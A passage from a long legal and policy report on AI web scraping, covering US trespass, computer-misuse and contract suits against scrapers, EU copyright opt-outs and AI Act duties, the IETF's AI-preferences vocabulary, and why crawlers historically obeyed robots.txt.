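While its lawsuit was failing, Google kept changing its search pages to make scraping harder. In September 2025 it removed a setting that let a program get 100 results with one request. Scrapers then needed ten requests for the same number of results, and the marketing company Semrush confirmed within a day that its costs for this work had risen tenfold. One data company found a workaround that cut its costs by 80%, but Google blocked it within five days. In early October Google limited one of SerpApi's workarounds to three results. By the end of October the marketing company Ahrefs had restored its tracking of the top 100 results, without explaining how.

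This was an arms race, but Google was raising scrapers' costs within days, while its lawsuit took seven months to reach a first ruling. In November 2026 Schwartz thought that Google was doing well at stopping many scrapers by technical means. Google has an advantage most websites lack, because search results go out of date and companies like SerpApi must keep returning for new ones. A scraper that has copied LWN's archive once has little reason to return for most of it.

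## Suing over unwanted access: trespass, computer-misuse law and website terms

Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, so it does little for a database of facts like PatronView's. US website owners have also sued scrapers on three older grounds that don't require them to own a copyright: interfering with their servers, breaking a computer-misuse law and breaching the site's terms.

### Trespass requires damage

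Trespass to chattels is the civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. US courts began applying it to bulk internet traffic in spam cases. CompuServe told Cyber Promotions to stop emailing its subscribers, but the company falsified its sender details and carried on. In 1997 a federal judge in Ohio ordered it to stop. The emails used up disk space and processing power and annoyed customers. The judge considered this enough, even though nothing was broken, because property can lose value to its owner without physical damage.

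A Californian judge extended trespass law to scraping in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site, sent eBay up to 100,000 scraping requests a day. When eBay blocked 169 IP addresses, Bidder's Edge switched to proxies. Its scraper made only about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, which the site could handle. The judge still ordered it to stop, mainly because other companies would otherwise do the same and together could slow or crash the site.

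The California Supreme Court narrowed the tort of trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees and got around its attempts to block them. Intel's computers kept working normally. The court ruled that trespass does not cover a message that "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning" (quoted in McCarthy, 2025, *Reddit Challenges Anthropic's Scraping to Create Generative AI Models*). It did not count the time employees spent reading the emails or Intel spent trying to block them, because neither was an injury to the computers.

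That disadvantages sites whose main expense is an administrator's time. Kernel.org could still show actual impairment, because scrapers tie up part of its computing power. Large platforms have more trouble showing it. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had tried to access its data more than 100,000 times since July 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data* (2025). That is about 300 attempts a day on a site with more than 100 million daily users. If each user opened a single page, the bots would have added about 0.0003% to the traffic. Reddit complained of diminished server capacity but gave no percentage, and McCarthy argues that a burden this small shouldn't count as a tort.

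Trespass therefore suits small, overloaded sites best, and they are the least able to pay for a lawsuit.

### Computer-misuse law and public pages

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a 1986 anti-hacking law that also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what it was allowed, and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Practically any computer on the internet counts as protected.

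The loss requirement is easier to meet than the harm requirement in *Hamidi*, because the Act's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence. At an assumed $100 an hour, 50 hours of an administrator's work would meet the $5,000 threshold.

Proving a lack of authorisation is harder. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit applied this to hiQ Labs, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles to sell analyses of employees to their employers. Although LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop and used software to block its bots, the court concluded that hiQ had probably not broken the Act, because a page open to the public has no gate and visitors need no authorisation to read it.

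This contrasts with Judge Engelmayer's view that SearchGuard can be a lock even though any person can read the pages behind it. A bot check on a public site may therefore count as a barrier under Section 1201 but not under the CFAA. Robots.txt is even less likely to count as a barrier. Goldman thinks a scraper sued for trespass or computer misuse could cite the Ziff Davis ruling to argue that the file has no legal effect.

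A website has a stronger legal claim against scrapers when its content is behind a login. Power Ventures used people's Facebook passwords, with their consent, to collect their data, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. LWN could get this protection only by putting its archive behind a login, which Corbet has refused to do.

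### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to decide who accesses a website when a person asks an AI agent to use it. Perplexity's Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon complained that the Assistant did not identify itself and broke Amazon's terms, and in March a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep it off the site.

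The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. It held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the Act, and that the user accesses Amazon's computers because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with them. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of AI agents to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

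The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. Cooley notes that a company whose own servers contact the website might still be liable. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to the legal writer Yona.

In comments published with McCarthy's article, Goldman compares the ruling with Ticketmaster's case against RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG supplied software that brokers ran themselves. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had to sue the brokers, although it won against RMG under other laws.

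The ruling protects the kind of agent that sites find hardest to block. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which got through all nine defended sites in Fayolle and colleagues' tests, both run on the user's own computer. A scraper that routes its requests through other people's televisions probably can't use the same defence. Perplexity's users asked to visit Amazon, but a television's owner doesn't know about the request, so only the bot operator intended it.

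### When website terms bind a scraper

A website's terms can forbid scraping that no statute forbids, but only someone who agreed to the terms can breach them. Courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a visitor accepts by ticking a box or pressing a button. They are reluctant to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which sit behind a link and supposedly bind anyone who uses the site. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the site has to show that the visitor knew about the terms or that the link was prominent enough for a reasonable visitor to notice.

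LinkedIn eventually beat hiQ with a breach-of-contract claim. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, and the district court found that it had breached the agreement's ban on scraping.

A scraper can accept a website's terms and still not breach them if they are too narrow. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and access to proxies, for collecting public pages from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had accounts on both services, but in January 2024 a judge ruled against Meta because its terms governed people's use of the services and did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out.

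Atkinson (2025) argues in *Putting GenAI on Notice* that a website's terms can bind scrapers that never click anything. A bot that copies an entire site also copies its terms. If those terms forbid scraping or AI training, the bot's operator has, in his view, actual notice of them and breaks a contract by continuing. He would be more lenient toward nonprofits whose main purpose is scientific research.

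McCarthy says no California precedent supports attributing a bot's knowledge to its owner. Courts in Indiana and New York have held that website terms may bind a sophisticated business without proof that it saw them, and a Texas court reached the same conclusion when the business had a similar agreement on its own site. AI companies publish terms too, so the Texas reasoning could fit them well. But a site that relies on a bot's visit to its terms page must also connect that visit to the rest of the scraping. If one address fetches LWN's terms and 800,000 others fetch its articles, LWN can't show that one operator sent them all.

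### Does copyright law override the terms?

A scraper that has agreed to a site's terms can still argue that federal copyright law overrides them, because contract claims arise under state law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides a state claim if copyright covers that kind of material and the claim protects a right equivalent to copyright. The claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying.

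In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed X's suit against Bright Data. X's users own their posts and X holds only a licence to them, yet X wanted to control who could copy the posts and to charge for copying. Alsup thought this would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had designed, which allows fair use, meaning some copying without the owner's consent. He also found that X had not plausibly alleged harm to its servers.

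Reddit, which doesn't own its users' posts either, sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged breach of contract, trespass to chattels, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and interference with its user contracts. It made no copyright claim. Vivek Jayaram, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, thinks Reddit wants to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove. Anthropic denied Reddit's claims and moved the case to federal court, arguing that the case was really about copyright.

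Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's suit against Anthropic back to state court on March 30, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes her view that the claims concern limits on access, "technical trespass and server impairment", broken promises about users' privacy, and misrepresentations by Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) explains how she found an extra element in each claim. For example, the contract claim depends on a ban on commercial scraping that goes beyond anything in copyright law, and the interference claim concerns privacy rights that Reddit promised its users.

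The ruling matters to AI companies because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. A company could persuade one court that training a model on Reddit's posts was fair use and still owe Reddit damages in another court for breaking its terms.

However, Thompson decided only where the case belongs. She wrote that Reddit's agreement binds Anthropic, but relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Its lawyer had called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Federal judges must also send a case back to state court if they have any doubt that it belongs in federal court, so Anthropic had the harder task. In state court, Anthropic can still deny that any contract exists, and can probably raise the copyright argument again as a defence.

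Reddit may struggle to prove that it had a contract with Anthropic. It relies on a link to its user agreement, which Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, found by scrolling to the bottom of a side column on the home page. Goldman thinks a win on that basis would upend online contract law. He suggests Reddit could do better by showing that Anthropic's employees had opened Reddit accounts, which requires accepting the terms.

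Judge Engelmayer's ruling in Reddit's New York case also conflicts with Thompson's. Both cases included claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, and in both Reddit alleged that the defendants had bypassed technical safeguards. Thompson thought this set the claims apart from copyright, but according to Loeb & Loeb, Engelmayer thought they were still mainly about copying and dismissed them. Reddit made no contract claim in New York, so Engelmayer did not decide whether claims based on website terms can survive.

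### Atkinson's case for reviving trespass

Courts ask whether a scraper has harmed the server, but Atkinson (2026) argues in *In the Mood to Exclude* that the property at stake is the whole website. A website can lose much of its value when chatbots answer from its pages and readers stop visiting, even if the server runs perfectly. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, treats a loss of value as harm, and Atkinson says courts have overlooked this.

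Atkinson answers the common objection that a scraper takes nothing away, since the owner still has the page, by comparing scraping to opening a stranger's backpack and copying a poem inside. He argues that the backpack's owner still has the poem but was entitled to keep the intruder out. He acknowledges that some lawyers would not call this trespass without further harm, but says websites have a stronger case because AI scraping does cause harm.

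Under his proposal, a site would first have to make a serious effort to exclude bots. He considers Cloudflare's blocking sufficient and a login pop-up insufficient. Any bot that got past a sufficient barrier would be trespassing, however easily it did so. A site's defence would then only have to make the refusal clear, because the site could rely on the courts to deal with scrapers that got through.

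The proposal fits the CompuServe ruling but conflicts with *Hamidi*. Intel's computers delivered Hamidi's emails correctly, and the company lost working hours because of what its employees then did with them. A publisher's server likewise delivers articles correctly, and the publisher loses readers because of what a chatbot then does with them. To distinguish the two, a California court would have to accept that a website is a separate piece of property. Atkinson cites *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit treated a domain name as property. But there a fraudster had taken the name from its owner, while a scraper leaves the owner in control of the site.

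An owner would also have to prove the loss. PatronView's figures show how few visitors Anthropic sends back, but not how many people would have visited if the chatbot had never read the site.

Atkinson wants to use trespass to avoid copyright preemption, but relying on lost readers as the harm could make preemption harder to avoid, even with good evidence of the loss. A trespass claim based on server impairment should escape preemption because impairment is plainly different from copying. Readers are lost because somebody copied an article and used it, so a claim based on that loss looks much more like a copyright claim. Courts might therefore accept that the publisher was harmed but still hold the claim preempted. PatronView would face a related objection, because the claim would let it control facts that copyright law leaves anyone free to copy.

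The proposal seems strongest for a site that has both blocked bots and suffered an overload. Under *Hamidi*, such a site can already sue.

### What a lawsuit would involve for LWN

LWN could show harm, since it turned away real readers during the attack from more than 800,000 addresses. It would then have to find someone to sue. US courts sometimes let a plaintiff sue an unnamed "John Doe" and require internet providers to identify the customers behind particular addresses. But many of those providers are abroad, and the customer is usually a household, not the scraper's operator.

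Velmont (2025) shows why in *Legal remedies*, a comment on LWN. Velmont once worked for Hola, which gave people a free VPN (a service that hides a user's location) and sold the use of their connections to companies that wanted to scrape or check websites. A cooperating household could at best lead LWN to a proxy company like Hola. LWN would then need that company's records to find out which customer had requested its pages. One household could be enough, so LWN wouldn't have to trace all 800,000 addresses, but the attempt would fail if the company kept no records or ignored a US court.

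If LWN did find an operator, it would still have to separate that operator's share of the damage from everyone else's. The reasoning in *eBay* helps to stop a scraper, but not to work out how much of the damage each scraper caused.

Scraping may add little to a site's computing bill. At 2 cents per core per hour, the 14 to 16 cores that kernel.org devotes to scrapers cost about $2,500 to $2,800 a year, before staff time. A lawsuit that took 100 hours of a lawyer's time at an assumed $400 an hour would cost $40,000. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, although a court can make the loser pay in a Section 1201 case. Trespass and contract claims have no minimum award like Section 1201's $200 for each act of circumvention. A small site that wins can therefore add little to F in the inequality V > C + pF, unless the court also orders the scraper's operator to stop.

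Police can do more against scrapers than a small site such as LWN can. The FBI seized NetNut, a residential proxy platform, in July 2026, and LWN did not have to identify or sue anyone.

### Which operators these suits can reach

Undeclared scrapers are almost entirely out of reach. Even Reddit, which has far more money than LWN, could not find AWMProxy.

Companies that sell scraped data, even foreign ones such as Bright Data and Oxylabs, are easier to find and sue. But Bright Data's win against Meta shows that a seller can often avoid contract claims by scraping only public pages while logged out. Section 1201, where it applies, is a greater threat to these companies.

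The Amazon ruling protects an agent's developer from computer-misuse claims, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers and when the agent works through the user's computer. The court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with its users, but few shops would want to enforce their terms against their own customers. A news site that lets people read without an account may not have a contract with them.

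AI labs with declared crawlers are the best targets for a lawsuit. They identify themselves, they can pay damages, and they can't easily deny knowing a site's terms once it has sent them a letter about those terms. They are also the easiest to block, so a site that only wants them to stop usually doesn't need to sue. Damages are mainly useful for what a block can't undo, such as copies the lab made earlier. Reddit can measure that loss by the fees that Google and OpenAI pay for its data. Most websites have never sold a licence, so they would have to persuade a court that someone would have bought one.

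## Duties on AI developers: copyright opt-outs and crawler rules

Each of those lawsuits tries to trace a request for a web page back to whoever sent it. Legislators can instead regulate the company that uses the data. If an AI developer may not train on a page whose owner has opted out, the ban applies whether the developer's own crawler fetched the page or a supplier did so through someone else's device, such as a television. The supplier may be untraceable, but the developer is easier to identify because it has a product to sell.

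### How the EU opt-out works

The European Union's rules rest on a copyright exception in Article 4 of a 2019 directive. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information, unless the owner has expressly reserved their rights. For content on the public web, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as a suitable way to do this.

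The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers have argued over whether training a chatbot counts as text and data mining. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who proposes rulings to the EU's highest court, gave his view in November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) describes the case as the court's first on generative AI. The case began when the Hungarian publisher Like Company accused Google of using its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions.

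Szpunar advised the judges not to rule on training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He added that Article 4 generally permits such training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). If the judges disagreed about Article 4, developers would generally need permission from every owner, rather than only having to exclude the works of owners who refuse. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, but Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that they often follow such advice. Szpunar would also require lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries.

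Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, companies that have put a new general-purpose model on the EU market since August 2025 must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained the model on. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for older models. The European Commission enforces these duties and has been able to fine companies since August 2026, though it doesn't appear to have done so yet. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and adds that a company may have to withdraw its model from Europe.

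A developer with a turnover of €10 billion that trained on ten billion pages could be fined at most €300 million, or 3 cents a page. That is about 200 times what the $5 million scraping company in the Section 1201 example stood to lose per request. If the developer made 0.08 cents a page, like the invented operator, a chance of just under 3% of paying the maximum fine would wipe out its expected profit.

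A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Its signatories promise that their crawlers, and any that others run on their behalf, will obey robots.txt. The promise also covers any changes the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) makes to robots.txt (Financier Worldwide, *Data scraping, AI and the battle for the open web*, 2025).

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. Meta had refused to sign, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was on the list. The Act still binds companies that do not sign, and they have to show in some other way that they respect opt-outs.

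### When an opt-out counts

Article 4 doesn't define "machine-readable", and national courts disagree about it. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) compares their rulings:

| Court | Date | What an opt-out needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court | 2024 | Ordinary sentences in a website's terms could be enough, since language models can read them |
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | No particular format, but automated systems must be able to detect and process it in practice |
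| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban on scraping in a policy on a public web page can be enough |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | December 2025 | Software must be able to interpret it and leave the content out automatically |

Both Hamburg rulings concern LAION, a German non-profit that compiled a dataset of more than 5.85 billion images and descriptions for training AI. LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency whose website prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. LAION used the picture to check whether it matched its description, so the disputed copying took place before anyone trained a model on the dataset.

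The appeal court ruled for LAION on two grounds. heise online's *AI Training* explains that LAION qualified for a separate exception for scientific research, which copyright owners can't opt out of. The court also held that the agency's ban was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. Open Future doubts that a court would say the same about copying in 2025, because language models can now extract the meaning of ordinary sentences. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

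If opt-outs written in plain sentences come to count, a website's terms could matter more in Europe than in the United States. US courts hesitate to enforce terms against a visitor who never clicked "agree", but under Article 4 the owner only has to withdraw a permission, which doesn't require the visitor's agreement. Until the German court rules, robots.txt is the safer choice because crawlers have processed it automatically for decades.

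### Answers written from fetched articles

Szpunar treats AI training separately from chatbots fetching articles to answer questions. The 2019 directive gave press publishers their own right over online use of their articles. In his view, a chatbot's answer may breach that right, depending on how the chatbot got the article and how much of it the answer reuses.

A publisher has a stronger case if the chatbot circumvented an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, meant to restrict access to the article or extraction of it. This gives European publishers a reason to keep defences that bots can beat, much as Section 1201 does in the United States. A bot filter on a free article might also qualify, because the wording covers extraction as well as access, although the press release mentions only paywalls.

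A publisher also has a stronger case if the answer reproduces the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. An answer that only retells the facts does not infringe, because the right protects the investment in writing the article, not the news itself. Chatbots can therefore keep taking readers from a news site as long as they paraphrase its stories and fetch them lawfully.

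Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. Under the Ninth Circuit's computer-misuse ruling, by contrast, it was Perplexity's users who accessed Amazon's site.

### US rulings on training

US copyright law has no opt-out. A developer that trains on copyrighted work without permission relies on fair use, which courts decide by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Ropes & Gray reports that the US Copyright Office considers both building a training dataset and fetching pages to answer a user's question to involve copying, but has declined to say that training is always or never fair.

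In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. The same month another judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. Both decisions depend on the facts of each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

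Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Few websites could expect a similar settlement. Anthropic settled under the threat of statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. US law generally reserves these damages for owners who registered their copyright before the copying began, and hardly anyone registers blog posts or forum comments.

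The first appeals court to rule on AI training was less favourable to developers. Ross Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, and hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos. The writers took many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment, and the trial judge found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes. Ross used the memos to teach a search tool which passages from court opinions answered a lawyer's question.

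On September 29, 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use, because Ross had built a direct competitor with a very similar purpose. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her as calling the use "minimally transformative at best". Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

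Ross's tool only returned existing passages, and the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Lawyers still expect the ruling's reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A newspaper could argue that a chatbot answering questions about the news competes with it as Ross competed with Westlaw. The chatbot's developer would reply that its product writes new text and has many other uses.

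Judge Stein has to consider such arguments in the OpenAI litigation, where the defendants have asked for judgment without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told him that a market in training licences already exists and that unlicensed training harms it. This argument is circular, because companies have less reason to buy licences if training is lawful without them. Still, AI companies have bought licences from Reddit and news publishers, which is some evidence of a market, although they may have done so partly for fear of lawsuits.

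### Pending bills in the United States, and Britain's position

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act and New York's bill on undisclosed crawlers would regulate how bots present themselves, but enforcers would still have to detect disguised bots and find out who sent them.

Other federal bills would put duties on developers. The TRAIN Act, which senators reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records if they suspect that it trained on their work. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the same month would let owners sue companies that train on their work without consent. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a general description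 of their training data, but its law gives website owners no right to refuse the use of their content for training.

British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception that would let copyright holders opt out, similar to the EU's. Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government said that this was no longer its preferred approach. Developers can also train abroad. In November 2025 the High Court rejected an argument by Getty Images, a photo agency, that an image generator trained outside Britain was itself an infringing copy of its pictures, and Getty appealed.

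### A standard way to refuse

Robots.txt has no standard way to specify what a bot may do with a page it fetches. Site owners who want their pages to appear in search results but not in training data depend on each company to provide separate bot names for the two uses. In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group to create a common set of terms for expressing these preferences.

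The group thought it had nearly finished by June 2025, but a final request for comments in September drew a response the organisers had not expected, according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). They moved their deadlines from August 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025, participants discussed defining categories by an AI system's output rather than its input, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). By March 2026 they had removed many of the contentious terms, according to IETF minutes (2026).

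The draft that remained in August 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines only two uses, training a generative model and search. A site could publish "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse training and allow search. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies, although a private licence can override both. The draft carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus, so the group had still not agreed even on this short version in the month of its revised deadline.

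The search category covers services that direct people to the original page, but not summaries. A chatbot that fetches an article and summarises it without training on it falls outside both the search and training categories, so the site's preference counts as "unknown". According to the IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials*, one participant called this the central issue and "very important for the future of the web". Such summaries are also the use most likely to reduce a publisher's readership.

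Keller and Thomson state that the vocabulary doesn't oblige anyone to follow a preference. In Europe, though, the law could create that obligation. If the IETF added the vocabulary to robots.txt, the Code's signatories would already have promised to follow it. EFF objects to the project partly for this reason. It accuses some companies of trying to build their business models into technical standards that should stay neutral, and it argues that preference signals would help give websites a veto over lawful scraping by researchers, archivists and others.

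Jo Levy, the lawyer who wrote the Financier Worldwide article, adds that such signals would reach further than copyright does, because website owners would use them to refuse access to facts that nobody owns, such as prices, and to posts that belong to their users. The draft does not solve this problem. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that a preference in robots.txt identifies only the server it came from, which may not belong to the copyright owner.

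Cloudflare and a group of publishers have already released vocabularies that compete with the draft's. Paul Keller, one of the draft's editors, who also wrote the Open Future analysis of the LAION case, fears that without an open standard, private systems like these will become the basis for charging bots to read the open web. EFF also wants to avoid a web that only paying bots can read, but it thinks a standard could help create one.

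EFF is right that a standard would give some refusals legal force they now lack. But EU law already recognises opt-outs, and without an agreed format, courts will keep deciding case by case which ones are valid. A narrow vocabulary seems less dangerous to researchers than broad bans in a website's terms, because a site that refuses only training does not restrict other uses.

### What these duties would change for a website

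Copyright opt-outs limit copying and reduce server load only as a side effect. A site like kernel.org would benefit if crawlers obeyed its robots.txt file, but a preference such as "train-ai=n" would not reduce its load, because crawlers could still fetch every page for some other purpose. None of these rules limits how quickly a crawler may request the pages a site leaves open.

A developer might also use data that somebody else collected. The Code covers crawlers that work on a signatory's behalf, but a dataset that another company compiled earlier is a harder case. A research organisation like LAION can lawfully mine pages whose owners have opted out of commercial mining. A commercial developer that downloads the same works for training makes its own copies, so it should still need to check for opt-outs under Article 4.

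The AI Act's preamble states that the copyright duty applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Copyright itself, however, is territorial, and Szpunar discussed training outside the EU only hypothetically and reserved the right to refine his views. A company might therefore train in Virginia without infringing any European copyright and still face a fine for ignoring European opt-outs. A company with no business in Europe faces little risk under either rule.

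Even a regulator would struggle to detect a breach. The Commission's template for the public summary asks a large developer to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. A small site may not appear on the list even if the developer copied all of it.

Investigators could adapt the canary-token study by setting up test sites whose robots.txt files refuse all bots from the first day. If a chatbot repeated a detail that the site had given to only one visitor, some crawler must have ignored the file, though that crawler might belong to a search engine or supplier rather than the chatbot's developer. If no chatbot repeated such a detail, that would prove little, because a model can train on a page without being able to repeat it. Like Company faced the same difficulty. Szpunar accepted that Gemini had presumably used its articles in answers, but he found no support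 for the claim that Google had trained on them.

The best evidence is the developer's own records of what it collected. The Commission can demand these records and fine a company that withholds them or supplies misleading ones. According to heise online, the Hamburg appeal court ruled in the LAION case that the party using the data must prove it complied with a valid opt-out. The website's owner has to prove only that the opt-out was there and in a form that a machine could act on.

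## Public pressure, voluntary rules and paid access

An AI developer that buys a finished dataset may not break any law, even if the seller overloaded thousands of small sites to collect it. Many website administrators would still blame the developer, because its money pays for the next round of scraping. Their moral objection applies to anyone who runs abusive scrapers, funds them or uses the results.

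### Who should bear the cost

DeVault's *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025) made the best-known version of the argument. A cost is external when it falls on someone outside the activity that causes it. For several months, DeVault had spent between 20% and 100% of each working week holding off AI crawlers. SourceHut was still having dozens of brief outages a week, and important projects were running weeks or months late. Ryabitsev confirmed on social media that the essay wasn't exaggerating, and said that he was probably dealing with bots at any given time too.

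Staff time is the larger part of this cost. At $100 an hour, half of one person's working year comes to about $100,000, while the processors that kernel.org devotes to scrapers would cost less than $3,000 a year to rent.

DeVault had made similar complaints before AI crawlers appeared, about others who saved money by using SourceHut's servers carelessly. SourceHut began charging for its automated build service because people were using it to mine cryptocurrency. It later threatened to block a Google service that was copying terabytes of its code every day.

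In the essay, DeVault asks readers to stop using, promoting and building large language models, and refuses ever to work again with people who develop them. Chatbot users usually can't find out whether a developer's crawlers behave well, and a boycott of all chatbots gives careful companies no advantage over careless ones. Ftrain's *The Spiders Versus the Web* is more selective. It expresses hope for "ethical AI" that obeys robots.txt, downloads Wikipedia's source files instead of crawling its pages, and comes with its ingredients labelled.

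Ryabitsev listed "overscraping" with overfishing, overlogging and overgrazing. The comparison fits server capacity well, because each scraper gets all the benefit of its requests while every visitor shares the slowdown. A copied article is still there for the next reader, so the comparison fits text less well, although scraping may make owners less willing to keep publishing.

EFF accepts the complaint about overload but not the wider objection to scraping. It calls automated access a fundamental technique for archivists, computer scientists and ordinary users, provided they cause no damage. DeVault argues in a later essay on SourceHut's data that AI companies have no right to it, however politely they collect it. SourceHut's proposed terms combine both positions. A bot must obey robots.txt, identify its operator with contact details, and keep its request rate low enough not to slow the site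 for others. It may then collect data for search, archiving or open-access research, but not for training AI. EFF could probably accept the rules about behaviour while rejecting the ban on AI training, so the behaviour rules have a better chance of becoming a shared norm.

### Why crawlers obeyed robots.txt

According to TinyFish's *the bargain that held for thirty years*, robots.txt began in 1994, after a crawler run by Charles Stross kept overloading Martijn Koster's server. Koster responded with a text file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. The main search engines followed it for decades, though nothing enforced it.

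Crawler operators had good reasons to follow voluntary rules. There were few large crawlers, so an administrator could learn their names and notice when one broke the rules. Their owners were known, so a site could complain to a company and block it if it ignored the complaint. Most importantly, both sides benefited, because search engines needed fresh pages and websites wanted visitors. *the context of scraping control*, a paper for an IETF workshop, describes the relationship as a "mutualistic affair" that grew up without deliberate deal-making.

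AI scraping has weakened all three conditions. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compiled a list of 63 AI user agents, and a site owner who wants to refuse them by name has to keep up with every change. Residential proxies hide who runs many of the bots. Websites also benefit less from being crawled. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows this with Cloudflare's counts of how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor it sends back. The figure for Google is about five. Anthropic's was 286,000 in January 2025, 38,000 that July and below 2,000 in July 2026, after it split its traffic among crawlers with separate purposes. OpenAI's was in the high hundreds by mid-2026, and Perplexity's was about 190.

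These ratios probably overstate the imbalance, because visits from phone apps often don't reveal where the visitor came from. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells the remedy. Even so, a site has little reason to welcome a company that sends it one visitor for every 2,000 pages it copies, and the company loses little if the relationship ends after it has copied them.

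### Which crawlers still comply

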